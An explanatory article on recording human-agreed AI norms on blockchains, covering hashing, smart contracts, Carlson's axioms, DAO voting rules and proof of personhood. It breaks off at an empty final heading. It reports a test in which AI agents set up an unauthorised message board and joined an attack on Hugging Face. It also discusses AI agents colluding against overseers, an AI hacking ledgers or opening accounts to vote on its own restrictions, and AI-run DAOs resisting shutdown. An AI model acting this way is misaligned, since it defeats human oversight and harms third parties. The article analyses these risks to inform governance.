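# Recording human-agreed norms for AI on distributed ledgers, and whether blockchain helps with value alignment

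## What does it mean to record norms for AI on a distributed ledger?

Recording a norm for AI on a distributed ledger means putting a rule about how an AI system should behave, or a short fingerprint of that rule, into a record that many computers keep in identical copies. The most familiar kind of distributed ledger is the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Some researchers and companies want to record norms on blockchains so that no single party can quietly alter them. For example, *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) lists decentralized governance and immutable audit trails among the uses of blockchain in AI research and development. Some of the confusion around the idea comes from words that have different meanings in AI and blockchain.

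### Values, norms and alignment

Value alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act according to human values. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides it into a technical part, how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values or principles to encode. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues analysed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. They treat alignment as a process that continues over time, in which people and AI agents spell out abstract values and put them into practice in different situations. A written list of rules would be one input to that process.

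It is also not obvious what an AI system should align with. Following instructions literally can go badly wrong. Gabriel cites an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Intentions and preferences are better targets, but people can intend harm or prefer what is bad for them. Gabriel favours alignment with principles, and he thinks the main difficulty is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than discovering the true moral theory. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly concludes that unless people work out the principles collectively, some will impose their views on others.

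Such a group will usually write down a norm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about, and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. For example, 100 people might agree on the sentence "The assistant must tell users that it is an AI" and want a company's chatbot to follow it. That sentence is a norm. The value behind it might be honesty, or respect for a user's right to decide whom to trust, and members who disagree about which matters more can still sign the same sentence. The sentence doesn't specify whether the assistant must say so at the start of every conversation or only when somebody asks, or what it should do when a user wants it to play a character in a story.

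Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose a way to score how well a norm serves a value. They list the sequences of situations that can arise under the norm, score each step by how much better or worse it leaves things with respect to the value, average the scores within each sequence, and then average across sequences. Their example is a self-driving car and the value "Safety". Under the norm "Always Drive Slow", the car stays safe and the score is 0. Under "Drive Fast when Safe", the car can move from safe to unsafe (a loss of 0.2) and then into an accident (a further loss of 0.4), and the average over four possible paths is about −0.22. The numbers are illustrative, and Barez and Torr acknowledge that their method has not been empirically validated. It also treats all paths as equally likely, although on real roads some are more likely than others. The example still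 illustrates the difference between a norm and a value, since the slow-driving rule does better on safety but a second value, such as efficiency, might favour the other rule.

### How a ledger holds a sentence

Blockchains are the most widely used distributed ledgers, according to *On the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Distributed Ledger Technology* (2020), though designs without blocks exist. Most blockchains have the same basic parts, which Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) describe in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

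The first is the hash. A hash function turns a file of almost any size into a short fingerprint, and anyone who runs the same function on the same file gets the same fingerprint. SHA-256, which many blockchains use, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The group saves its sentence in a file and computes the hash. If someone later changes "must" to "may", the new file has a different hash, with no visible resemblance to the old one. Yaga and colleagues print the hashes of two strings that differ in a single character:

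| Text | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| blockchain0 | bd4824d8ee63fc82392a6441444166d22ed84eaa6dab11d4923075975acab938 |
| blockchain1 | db0b9c1cb5e9c680dfff7482f1a8efad0e786f41b6b89a758fb26d9e223e0a10 |

A changed hash doesn't show how much the text has changed. Adding a space after the last word alters the hash as much as reversing the text's meaning would, so the group has to agree on the exact characters. In theory two different texts can share a hash, since there are infinitely many texts and only 2^256 hashes. Finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts on average. Yaga and colleagues estimate that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need roughly 36 trillion years to make that many.

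Next, the group records the hash on the ledger, a step engineers call anchoring. A member writes an entry containing the hash and signs it with a private key, a secret number whose public counterpart lets anyone verify the signature. The member sends the entry to the computers that run the ledger, called nodes, which check it and pass it to one another. One node eventually gathers it with other waiting entries into a block. The block's header contains a timestamp, a hash of the block's contents, and the hash of the previous block's header.

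That last item links the blocks into a chain. Suppose that a year later the company wants to replace the recorded hash with the hash of the "may" version. The replacement would change the hash of the block's contents and therefore its header, which would no longer match the value stored in the next block. Correcting that value would create the same mismatch one block later, and so on up to the present. The company would have to rebuild every later block and then persuade the other nodes, which hold copies of the original, to accept the substitute.

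The sentence can stay off-chain, for instance on the group's website. Anyone who finds a copy there can hash it and compare the result with the hash on the ledger. Somebody has to keep the text, because it can't practically be recovered from the hash.

The nodes also need a consensus mechanism, a procedure for agreeing on the next block. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, nodes race to solve a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. The puzzle is typically to find a number that gives the block a hash with enough leading zeros. On a fairly old machine, Yaga and colleagues needed 54 seconds and 10.7 million guesses for six zeros, and 78 minutes and 934 million guesses for seven. In proof of stake, nodes put up cryptocurrency, and their chance of adding a block depends on their share of the total. In the simplest version, a participant with 42% of the stake adds 42% of the blocks.

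Both methods suit public (or permissionless) ledgers, where anyone may add blocks. On a permissioned ledger, an owner or a consortium selects who may add them, and because the members know one another, they can use faster procedures that take fewer resources. Ishmaev (2025) stresses in *Ethics of Blockchain Technologies* that in any permissioned system a trusted party decides who can join and even who is who, whereas Bitcoin counts the work that nodes do and needs no lasting identities. The 100 people could anchor their sentence on a public ledger run by strangers, or they could set up a ledger with the company and a regulator as fellow members. With the second option, outsiders would have to trust the members not to rewrite the ledger together.

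Some blockchains can store and run programs called smart contracts, which the network's nodes execute exactly as written. The group could deploy one that holds the hash of the current norm and accepts a new hash only when 51 of the 100 members have signed it. Every node must get the same result from the same input, so a smart contract cannot fetch data from outside the ledger. It depends on an oracle, a person or service that supplies outside facts, and this limits the kinds of norm it can enforce.

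### Five steps from agreement to behaviour

Anchoring the sentence is one step in a longer sequence, and most of the sequence happens away from the ledger.

1. People agree on a norm. The 100 members discuss the wording and settle on their sentence.
2. Someone records it. A member anchors the hash, or writes the full sentence into the ledger.
3. The AI system receives it. A hash on a blockchain does nothing to a chatbot until the company feeds the sentence in. It can add the sentence to the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, or use it in training. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes two training routes: large datasets of moral judgements, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise its own outputs against written principles. Where the norm arrives as plain text, as Edelman and colleagues point out, everything rests on the language model's ability to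 interpret it.
4. The system acts on it. Receiving a norm and obeying it are different things. *Follow the Norm* raises the possibility that once a system moves from answering moral questions to carrying out tasks, the norms it has learned stop working as guardrails and become "variables in a strategic calculation". A chatbot with a sales target might disclose that it is an AI, but in the one place where few customers will read it.
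5. Someone checks. An auditor reads conversation logs or tests the chatbot, and compares its conduct with the recorded sentence.

Any of these can fail while the others succeed. The hash may remain unchanged on the ledger for ten years while the chatbot runs on a different text. A chatbot may also always disclose what it is because its developers trained it to, without any ledger being involved.

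### Three claimed properties and two kinds of consensus

Advocates of using ledgers for AI norms appeal mainly to immutability, distributed agreement and traceability. All three recur throughout *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?* (2025), a review of 46 studies on AI, blockchain and ethics.

Immutability means nobody can change an entry once it is on the ledger. It is relevant to step 2, and indirectly to step 5, because an auditor needs a fixed text to compare behaviour with. Yaga and colleagues think the word is too strong and prefer "tamper evident and tamper resistant". On some ledgers, the newest blocks can be replaced by a longer competing chain, and an attacker with most of the network's block-producing resources could rewrite older ones. A consortium can replace any number of blocks on its own permissioned ledger. Users can also agree to change a ledger. After an attacker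 took $50 million from a smart contract on Ethereum in 2016, a clear majority of the currency's holders voted for a new version of the blockchain that returned the money, and the old version continued as Ethereum Classic.

Traceability means that anyone with access can follow the history of entries, including their order and signatures. This applies mostly to step 5. An auditor could establish which sentence the group had anchored in March and which key signed it. The auditor could also trace the chatbot's outputs, provided that someone had entered them truthfully. Neither property affects the system's behaviour at step 4. Authors who want a ledger to do that generally turn to smart contracts.

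Distributed agreement, the third property, is the ability of many computers to settle on one version of the record without a central operator. It concerns step 2, but much of the literature extends it to step 1 by using the word "consensus" for both. One of the review's research questions is how blockchain-based consensus mechanisms can help humans vote on ethical principles. Dusan Ramljak, a co-author, said in Penn State's *Q&A* that these mechanisms "allow a broad set of participants to vote on ethical rules". *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) uses the word most broadly, describing religion, money, elections, financial ledgers and the training of AI models as forms of consensus.

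Consensus among a ledger's computers means that they agree on what the record contains, not that people agree on the norm it records. A ledger can carry a vote on a norm. Members submit ballots as signed entries, a smart contract counts them, and the consensus mechanism ensures that all the nodes hold the same ballots and the same total. If 60 members voted for the norm and 40 against, the nodes would agree on that result, but 40 people would still oppose the norm. The consensus mechanism also doesn't check whether a norm is good, so the nodes would agree just as completely on an entry that read "The assistant must never tell users that it is an AI".

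## What has been proposed, and why a ledger?

Proposals to use blockchains for AI safety go back at least to 2014, when the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published an article on cryptocurrencies, smart contracts and AI. Some later authors would store an AI system's values on a ledger, and others would use one to record training data or count votes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has twice suggested that AI researchers borrow methods from blockchain designers, but neither suggestion involves putting norms on a ledger. Nearly all of this work is conceptual.

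### Lessons from smart contracts

Nick Szabo described smart contracts in the 1990s, before blockchains existed. He compared them to a vending machine, which releases a product when the buyer pays, with no third party to check that both sides have kept the bargain. According to Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), Omohundro applied the idea to AI. He imagined smart contracts connecting autonomous agents to the many legal codes that people live under, and to future codes written to keep AI's dealings with people safe. If the law required a licence for some purchase, a contract could block the sale until the agent produced one. This would serve step 4 of the sequence from agreement to behaviour, in which the system acts on a norm. People would not need the ledger to agree on the law, because it would already exist.

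Buterin (2016), in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, argued that people in both AI safety and blockchain design try to control something clever with something simple and rigid. He compared AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and blockchain design to agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. He was writing shortly after the theft from The DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization whose members voted through a smart contract on Ethereum. The theft led to a new version of the Ethereum blockchain. The DAO's code had allowed a use of one function that its developers did not intend, and Buterin thought that AI developers faced the same problem with written goals. A superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might conclude that the most reliable method is to kill everyone,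 and if its developers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead.

Blockchain developers had already found some partial remedies. The DAO's rules imposed a long delay on every action, which left time to organise a rescue of the money. Some developers were adding curators, people with enough power to stop an attack but too little to do serious damage. Others were exploring formal verification, in which one program proves that another has a stated property, for example that nobody can take a certain action in less than seven days. Buterin also recommended that separate teams build the same component, so that one team's mistake would not appear in every version. He accepted that no proof could establish "honesty" in general. An AI laboratory could adopt all of these measures without a blockchain.

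### Carlson's eleven axioms

Carlson, a researcher in the neurosurgery department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, made a far more ambitious proposal in 2019. He was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that exceeds human capabilities. Such a system might improve its own code, use its new abilities to improve it again, and continue until one generation replaced another in fractions of a second. People could not review each generation before the next took over. Carlson concludes that the checks must run automatically and must sit where an AI cannot tamper with them, and he thinks a distributed ledger meets both requirements. He proposes eleven measures, which he calls axioms:

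1. Developers give access to AGI technology through licences sold on a market, rather than freely or through the state.
2. A ledger holds each system's ethics in public, so that nobody can alter, forge or delete them.
3. A ledger also holds a definition of morality as the absence of force and fraud.
4. Each system has a behaviour control structure, such as a behaviour tree (a branching control structure used in robotics and AI), with human-compatible values at its roots.
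5. Every important piece of hardware and software has a unique identification code.
6. Each component carries a "configuration item", a small program and set of parameters that lets other components check its settings, report errors or shut it down.
7. People and AI systems prove their identity with several kinds of evidence and a ledger.
8. Smart contracts enforce agreements.
9. Critical software runs as decentralized applications, programs on a distributed network with no central operator.
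10. A ledger keeps an audit trail of who used which component.
11. Society can ostracise a dangerous AI by denying it resources, with the help of petitions on a ledger.

Under this scheme, the ledger would hold some technology that the next generation of AGIs needs. A smart contract would release it only when the present generation, perhaps 500 competing AGIs, agreed that their successors met the required standards. The new generation would then control release to its own successors in the same way. Carlson takes the idea of blocking progress by default from cell division, where checkpoint signals block each stage until the cell passes certain tests. Humans would run the system at first, licensing technology to one another and then to AGIs, which would eventually license it among themselves.

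The ledger would therefore serve steps 2 to 5, mostly through smart contracts. Carlson pays less attention to step 1. By "ethics" he means whatever fundamental values an agent acts on, good or bad, so honour among thieves counts as an ethic. By "morality" he means one particular set of values, under which every voluntary transaction is moral. He prefers this definition because it is precise and, in his view, imposes nobody's values on anyone else. But he takes it from a school of free-market economics, and many people would reject it, so developers who wrote it into every AGI would be imposing it on them. Carlson also hopes for a universal and immutable set of values, which fits badly with Dusan Ramljak's remark to Penn State that alignment frameworks should be flexible enough to work across cultures.

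Carlson comes closest to recording an agreed norm when he discusses the Asilomar principles, a list of AI guidelines that 1,273 AI workers had signed by the time he wrote. He suggests archiving the principles and their signatories on a ledger, so that only a consensus of the signatories could amend them. Smart contracts might later deny technology to an AGI whose behaviour contradicted the principles. The archive would be easy to build, but enforcement would depend on somebody detecting the contradiction and reporting it to the contract, and Carlson doesn't explain how.

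### Are the axioms necessary and sufficient?

Carlson claims that his axioms are "necessary and sufficient" to prevent harm in most known AGI scenarios and to align AGI robustly with human values. He reached them by going through published lists of ways AI could become dangerous and assigning axioms to each. He assigns all eleven to the case of an AI that breaks its restrictions and fights for world domination, but does not describe how they would stop it. He adds that such an AI might gain unlimited control of resources by persuading people to hand them over in voluntary transactions, which his definition of morality would permit.

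Carlson makes this and several other concessions that count against the axioms being sufficient. He says the axioms by themselves do not seem to solve the problem of a "singleton", a single AGI with a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also says they offer no guaranteed solution if robots replace people, and do not stop an AI so persuasive that it doesn't need fraud. He suspects that a game-theoretic proof or simulation may be the most significant "missing axiom". He explains that he uses "ensuring" safety to mean reducing the probability of a dangerous outcome as far as possible, which is a much weaker claim than sufficiency.

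Carlson's argument that the axioms are necessary is no stronger. He imagines removing each one and lists what would go wrong. Without the ledger-based audit trail, for example, people could not trace which component had failed. This shows that they need some audit trail, but he would have to rule out every other kind to show that they need a ledger-based one. Some of the listed failures are only matters of degree, such as a "lessened ability" to detect a faulty configuration. The axioms are also less distinct than he intends, since he describes smart contracts as an example of decentralized applications and says that a configuration item becomes a smart contract when placed on a ledger.

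Alignment itself would depend on Axiom 4, the behaviour control structure. Carlson describes a system that derives every action logically from values at the root of a tree, which he acknowledges is an ideal. The language model behind a present-day chatbot has no such root where a developer could place a value. A ledger could protect the list of values perfectly without solving this problem.

The scheme also assumes that an AGI cannot hack the ledger, although Carlson lists hacking among the skills that could let an AI dominate the world. This assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2019. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's concern that advances in AI could undermine the cryptography that protects blockchains. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a joint statement in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google,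 OpenAI and other companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. An attacker who could forge signatures could approve a new set of values in the signatories' names without rewriting old blocks. Engineers can replace weak cryptography, but they need time, and Carlson's reason for using a ledger was that people might not have time.

Carlson built nothing and ran no simulations. He suggests calculating how hard it would be to hack the blockchain as the number of AGIs that must agree increases, but does not attempt the calculation. He accepts that a formal proof may be impossible and says extensive simulations must accompany any set of safety measures, including his own.

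### Recording data and sharing decisions

Carlson would put an AI's values on the ledger, but Kritikos (2020), in *What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI?*, was more interested in its data. This short note from the European Parliament's research service is advice to legislators, not a decision of the Parliament. Kritikos was concerned that people could not see how algorithms used in policing, social security and medical diagnosis reached their results, and that no standard method existed for reviewing their fairness. He referred to existing norms, such as transparency, one of seven requirements that an expert group had drawn up and the European Commission had endorsed. A ledger would help developers comply with such requirements and auditors check compliance, mainly by recording the data, variables and processes behind a decision.

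The title's "guarantee" is stronger than the text. Kritikos writes that blockchain could be seen as a means to ensure ethical deployment "under certain specific conditions". EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, uses the phrase "under specific circumstances" in the summary of its catalogue entry, *What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI?* Kritikos doesn't list the conditions, but he mentions ethical concerns about blockchain itself, including security flaws, energy use, privacy and accountability. He also cites a recent Parliament resolution on the ethical aspects of AI and robotics, but only for the principle of ethics by design, which means that developers build ethical requirements into a technology from the start, and not for any use of blockchain.

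Some of the benefits Kritikos expects do not follow from the technology. He suggests that traceability could be crucial in ensuring that data are reliable and "bias-free". A ledger can show that nobody has changed a set of hospital records since March, but if the hospital left out most of its elderly patients in February, they will still be missing. He also hopes that auditable records could solve AI's "black box problem", people's inability to tell how a model reached its answer. But a complete list of the data that went into a neural network does not explain how the network combined them. He proposes EU-wide pilot platforms to bring blockchain and AI together, but reports no trial of his own.

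A few companies control the most advanced AI, and Clifton and colleagues (2022) worry that an AGI built by one of them might reflect the moral views of very few people. Their main remedy is the DAO, whose members could vote on which AI projects to fund, what the terms of service should be and who may use the results. This covers steps 1 and 2. As an example of what they want to change, they describe a 2018 petition by about 4,000 Google employees against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare. Google gave up a military contract, but its managers kept the power to reverse that decision. They argue that a DAO governed by a diverse group could make such a policy binding.

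A smart contract can bind a DAO's treasury because the money is on the blockchain, but it cannot control a company's computers, staff or military contracts in the same way. The Google employees lacked voting power, which Google could have given them under its ordinary rules. Adopting a ledger would not have forced the company to do so.

For step 5, Clifton and colleagues suggest recording code changes, database updates and each retraining of a model. They would also record accidents, much as the aviation industry shares data about its own. They also want individuals to own their data and sell access to it, which might give developers more representative datasets. Their most direct link to alignment is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Private data and visible financial transactions would give such a system more behaviour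 to learn from. In this use, the ledger would provide evidence of what people want but would not record any norm they had agreed on.

Clifton and colleagues acknowledge new risks. One person can hold many blockchain accounts, and a coordinated group or a set of bots could buy enough voting tokens to capture a DAO. If a DAO discovered a technique that might lead to AGI, it would have to inform its voters before they could decide what to do, and any of them could leak it. An AI system might run a DAO with no people in it, sell its own content and spend the proceeds on computing power, and the network's security would make the DAO hard to shut down. Voters may also be poorly informed or simply disagree. The proposal is meant to bring in more diverse moral views, but in an informal survey of 422 DAO participants that the paper cites, 79% were men between 20 and 40.

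Algovera and SingularityNET were already using blockchains to decide on funding for AI projects. The paper's three authors worked at Algovera, which also funded the paper. They do not measure whether these arrangements made any AI system safer. More recent proposals are often narrower. Neulinger has proposed voting on ethical rules through a ledger, the company OpenMind has worked on rules for robots, and "proof of control" schemes are meant to show which norms a system ran under. *Leveraging Blockchain for Ethical AI* (Norta, Udokwu and colleagues, 2025) offers a conceptual framework for one application, preventing online sexual extortion.

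### Buterin's anti-collusion proposal

In September 2026 Buterin returned to his comparison from ten years earlier. According to a Turkish news report, *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi*, he was replying to the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who had written about AI agents secretly cooperating against their overseers. Drexler's example was a security test at OpenAI in July, in which about 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents objected, blocked data or refused to go along with a deceptive email, but they had no authority to stop the test or alert a responsible person, so the attack continued. Drexler reported that a monitoring system added later cut misbehaviour by a factor of more than 100.

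Buterin's post of 14 September treats this as a familiar problem with the roles reversed. Fixed rules govern people on a blockchain, while in AI safety people and weaker models try to oversee stronger models. Either arrangement fails if those being supervised can collude to defeat it. He drew on a 2020 essay of his, which discussed price fixing, vote buying, and large Bitcoin miners who might jointly attack the network. Its remedies included secret ballots, rewards or protection for those who expose a conspiracy, and rules that make the supporters of a decision bear some of its cost.

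Blockchain designers call this mechanism design, which means choosing rules and incentives so that participants gain little by breaking the rules together. Applied to AI, it suggests using models that differ from one another, limiting how much they can communicate, and giving separate monitoring systems the power to intervene. Models with the same goals, unlimited communication and a memory of past dealings would collude more easily. Developers could do all of this without a blockchain. Buterin did not propose recording norms or votes on a ledger, and he did not announce an Ethereum upgrade, product or standard. Nobody has yet shown how well the approach would restrain powerful models.

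The methods are not specific to blockchain governance, either. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) examines whether measures used against price-fixing and bid-rigging in markets and regulated industries could also work against collusion among AI agents. Some anti-collusion measures conflict with an open ledger. For example, a secret ballot discourages vote-buying because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted, but a public record of each person's vote would let the buyer check. Buterin's argument also applies to Carlson's scheme. If the 500 AGIs guarding the next generation's technology were copies of one model, or could talk freely, their agreement would be weak evidence that the technology was safe to release.

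Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a post of 9 February 2026 in which Buterin envisaged AI agents paying one another, posting security deposits and settling disputes on Ethereum. The blockchain would hold money and enforce agreements between agents, but it would not contain a list of human values.

### Four reasons for using a ledger

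Clifton and colleagues are motivated mainly by distrust of a single developer, which is also the simplest reason to anchor a norm. An anchored hash would expose a company that quietly reworded the 100 members' chatbot rule, but it would do little to limit the company's power over everything else, including how it trains the model. Buterin also worries about this wider power. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported his argument that a closed race to superintelligence would concentrate decisions in a few institutions. The article lists three remedies, none of which is a ledger of norms: wider defensive capacity, broader access to models that anyone can download, and splitting up model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

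Some authors focus more on cooperation between parties who do not trust one another. Carlson cites a design by Bore and colleagues in which researchers record the specifications and audit trails of their simulations on a ledger, so that they can rely on one another's results without an intermediary. Kritikos hopes for similar cooperation in sharing data. The same reasoning could apply to rival AI companies that agreed on a common rule but would not let any one of them keep the official copy. This reasoning is strongest when the companies cannot find a neutral record-keeper they would all accept.

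Carlson's distinctive reason for using a ledger is speed of enforcement, but blockchains seem poorly suited to it. Bitcoin's nodes add a block about every ten minutes, while Carlson fears that a malevolent AGI could emerge in a fraction of a second. A smart contract also runs only when someone calls it. His checkpoints partly avoid this problem, because a contract that withholds technology by default doesn't need to react quickly. But an AI that already has the technology, or can invent a substitute, doesn't need the contract to release it. Buterin drew almost the opposite lesson from The DAO, that the system should be slowed down so people have time to intervene.

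Carlson, Kritikos, and Clifton and colleagues all see public visibility as an advantage. Users could see which ethics a system is said to follow, and auditors could consult a shared record of changes and accidents. But the same openness could expose personal data or spread a dangerous discovery among thousands of voters, and the ledger shows only what somebody has entered.

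## Can ledger voting show what people agree on?

A ledger can show which accounts voted on a norm and the total, but this does not by itself show that people agree on the norm, because one person may control many accounts and the counting rule may give some voters far more weight than others. There is also little direct evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two technologies, concludes that community governance for AI alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". The most useful evidence comes from blockchain projects that vote on other matters and from public consultations about AI.

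### How a vote would run

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) describes the standard voting procedure in DAOs. Smart contracts set out who may decide and how, and governance tokens divide the voting power among the members. The 100 people with the chatbot rule could adapt this procedure. They would first write a list of eligible accounts, or a test for joining the list, into a smart contract. A member would then submit a proposal containing the hash of the new wording and a deadline, and each voter would sign a ballot with a private key. The contract would check the signatures, reject second ballots from the same account, weight the rest and add them up. If the proposal reached the threshold, the contract would record the new hash as the current norm, but the company would still have to give the chatbot the new text.

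Many DAOs vote on Snapshot, a separate platform that charges no transaction fees and stores votes off-chain. Snapshot authenticates voters by their blockchain addresses and calculates their voting power from their on-chain balances. A smart contract often carries out the decision. A signed ballot on Snapshot is as hard to forge as one on the ledger, but signatures don't prove that the platform kept every ballot. To rule out missing votes, an auditor would need some other record of them.

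The voting threshold affects how much agreement a result shows. If the contract requires 51 votes from the 100 members, a norm can pass only with the support of a majority of the group. But the norm could pass by seven votes to five, with 88 members not voting, if the contract requires only a majority of the ballots cast. Anyone could see from the ledger that 88 ballots were missing, but not whether those members were happy with the wording or had never heard of the vote.

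### The same opinions under different counting rules

Most DAOs weight votes by the number of tokens each member holds. Suppose a DAO has 100 members, of whom 99 hold one token each and one holds 2,500. The member with 2,500 tokens decides every question alone. If each person had one vote and the other 99 all disagreed with that member, they would win by 99 to 1.

Quadratic voting is a compromise between these rules. Casting v votes costs v² tokens or credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The most votes anyone can cast is therefore the square root of what they hold. The member with 2,500 tokens could cast 50 votes, and the other 99 members would still win.

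Quadratic voting also lets people express how strongly they feel. Suppose the group gives each member 100 credits to spread over several proposed norms. Sixty members mildly favour the chatbot rule and spend 4 credits each on it, which buys two votes each, or 120 in total. The other 40 strongly oppose it and spend 25 credits each, which buys five votes each, or 200 in total. The rule fails, although it would have passed by 60 to 40 with one vote per person. Both counts are correct, so the group has to decide beforehand whether strength of feeling should matter. A ledger would record either result equally well, but somebody who saw only "rejected" would not learn that most members supported the rule.

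The weakness of quadratic voting is that it rewards people for pretending to be several people, which is known as a Sybil attack. A budget of 100 buys 10 votes under one identity. If the same person splits it over 25 false identities, each has 4 credits and can buy two votes, so together they cast 50. In general, a budget B split equally over n identities buys

n × √(B/n) = √(nB) votes.

Voting power therefore grows with the square root of the number of identities. The other two rules respond differently to the same trick:

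| Counting rule | Votes from a budget of 100 under one identity | Votes when split over 25 identities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 100 | 100 | none |
| Quadratic | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| One vote per person | 1 | 25 | 25 times |

The member with 2,500 tokens would need only four accounts to win the quadratic vote. Each would hold 625 tokens, enough for 25 votes, giving the member 100 votes against the other members' 99. The danger is greater if the group gives each account free credits, because every false identity then adds to the member's total. With 25 accounts of 100 credits each, a member could cast 250 votes.

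Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, point out that blockchains lack a reliable way to verify unique human beings. Most have therefore tied membership to something scarce, either cryptocurrency or computing hardware. Token voting is so common partly because voters gain nothing by splitting their tokens between accounts. This makes the system hard to cheat, but people can easily get more votes by buying more tokens.

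Communities have also tried conviction voting, in which a member's voting power grows the longer they hold their tokens, and delegation, in which members assign their votes to a representative. Conviction voting rewards commitment but makes it harder to change course quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that none of these methods necessarily needs a blockchain. The 100 members could hold a quadratic vote with a spreadsheet if they trusted whoever kept it.

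### Who decides in existing DAOs

Token voting has concentrated power in practice. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Web 4.0* that as few as three to five voters can decide most votes in Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange for cryptocurrencies. Both have public rules and ballots, so anyone can see the concentration, but seeing it doesn't give other token holders more influence.

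Delegation can make this worse. It raises participation because people who have no time to study proposals can still have their tokens counted, but it may also give some delegates enormous voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) attributes much of this concentration to website design rather than manipulation. Tally, a popular site for choosing delegates, sorted them by voting power by default, so newcomers saw the most powerful delegates first and could easily add to their power. As an alternative to popularity, the study examines how well delegates match the people they represent, using their past votes, shared values and the topics they discuss in governance forums. A site could rank delegates by this match or shuffle its list, and either change would happen off-chain.

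When a few voters hold most of the tokens, a phrase like "60% support" is ambiguous. *DAO-AI* (2025) compares an AI agent's voting decisions with those of human DAO members, and measures agreement by both the share of voting power and the share of individual voters that sided with the agent. If three voters out of 100 held 60% of the tokens, and the agent agreed only with those three, it would score 60% by tokens and 3% by headcount. A report on a vote about AI norms would need to give both figures.

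Giving large token holders more say is arguably reasonable in Compound and Uniswap, where they have more money at risk, like large shareholders in a company. This argument is much weaker for AI norms. A rule about whether a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI affects everyone who talks to it, including people who own no tokens, and a person's wealth is a poor measure of how much the rule matters to them.

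### Letting people vote and keeping AI agents out

One vote per person would avoid this problem, but the group would need to know whether each account belonged to a different person. Neulinger addressed this in a three-page poster paper in 2023. *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*, a later review with Neulinger as first author, describes the paper's aim as letting people vote on the rules for AI without interference from AI agents. The review describes this as particularly important if AGI arrives, since an AI system that could open thousands of accounts could vote on its own restrictions.

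Neulinger's answer was proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to one unique human. The system might combine government identity documents with biometric features (measurements of the body). The paper's title calls this a consensus mechanism, so personhood would also replace computing power or cryptocurrency in running the ledger, which is separate from counting votes. In a 2025 paper, Neulinger and Sparer added zero-knowledge proofs, which could let voters prove they belong to the group without revealing who they are.

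In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman describe weaknesses in each of the main ways of establishing personhood. A central body that checks documents is vulnerable to censorship, so a government could keep its opponents out of a vote by refusing them credentials. Systems in which people vouch for one another are vulnerable to AI deepfakes. Biometric data can leak, and unlike a password, an iris or fingerprint cannot easily be replaced.

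The best-known biometric system is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises and converts the scan into an iris code. The system can then issue a World ID if the person doesn't already have one. *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?* refers to work claiming that zero-knowledge proofs make it unnecessary to store any user data permanently. Ohlhaver and colleagues, however, say that World keeps the iris code, and stores the scan only if the participant chooses. Some lasting record seems unavoidable, because the system can't recognise someone who comes back for a second ID unless it has something to compare them with.

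Ohlhaver and colleagues also describe how an attacker might steal an identity. World may let people who lose their ID get a new one at an Orb, which cancels the old one. An attacker with a copy of someone's iris data and equipment that could fool the Orb's heat and depth sensors might be able to claim that person's ID. The attacker could then vote as that person, but couldn't take the money in their wallet, which is protected by a separate private key. World acknowledges in its white paper that determined attackers will probably spoof or compromise Orbs. In a vote on AI norms, a compromised Orb could be worse than a stolen ID if it registered people who didn't exist.

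Other researchers favour credentials from several kinds of trusted institution. MIT Media Lab's *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online* describes a proposal by 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, who were responding to the growing difficulty of telling people from AI systems online. Such credentials could determine who may vote, whether or not a blockchain counts the ballots.

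None of these methods checks who decides how a member votes. A member could pass every test and then give an AI agent the private key, or ask it for advice and follow the advice each time. Xia and colleagues list governance voting among the capabilities that an autonomous agent might have on a blockchain, and human members may well find this convenient. A system that excluded AI agents from registration could therefore still count their decisions.

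### Real people with hidden controllers

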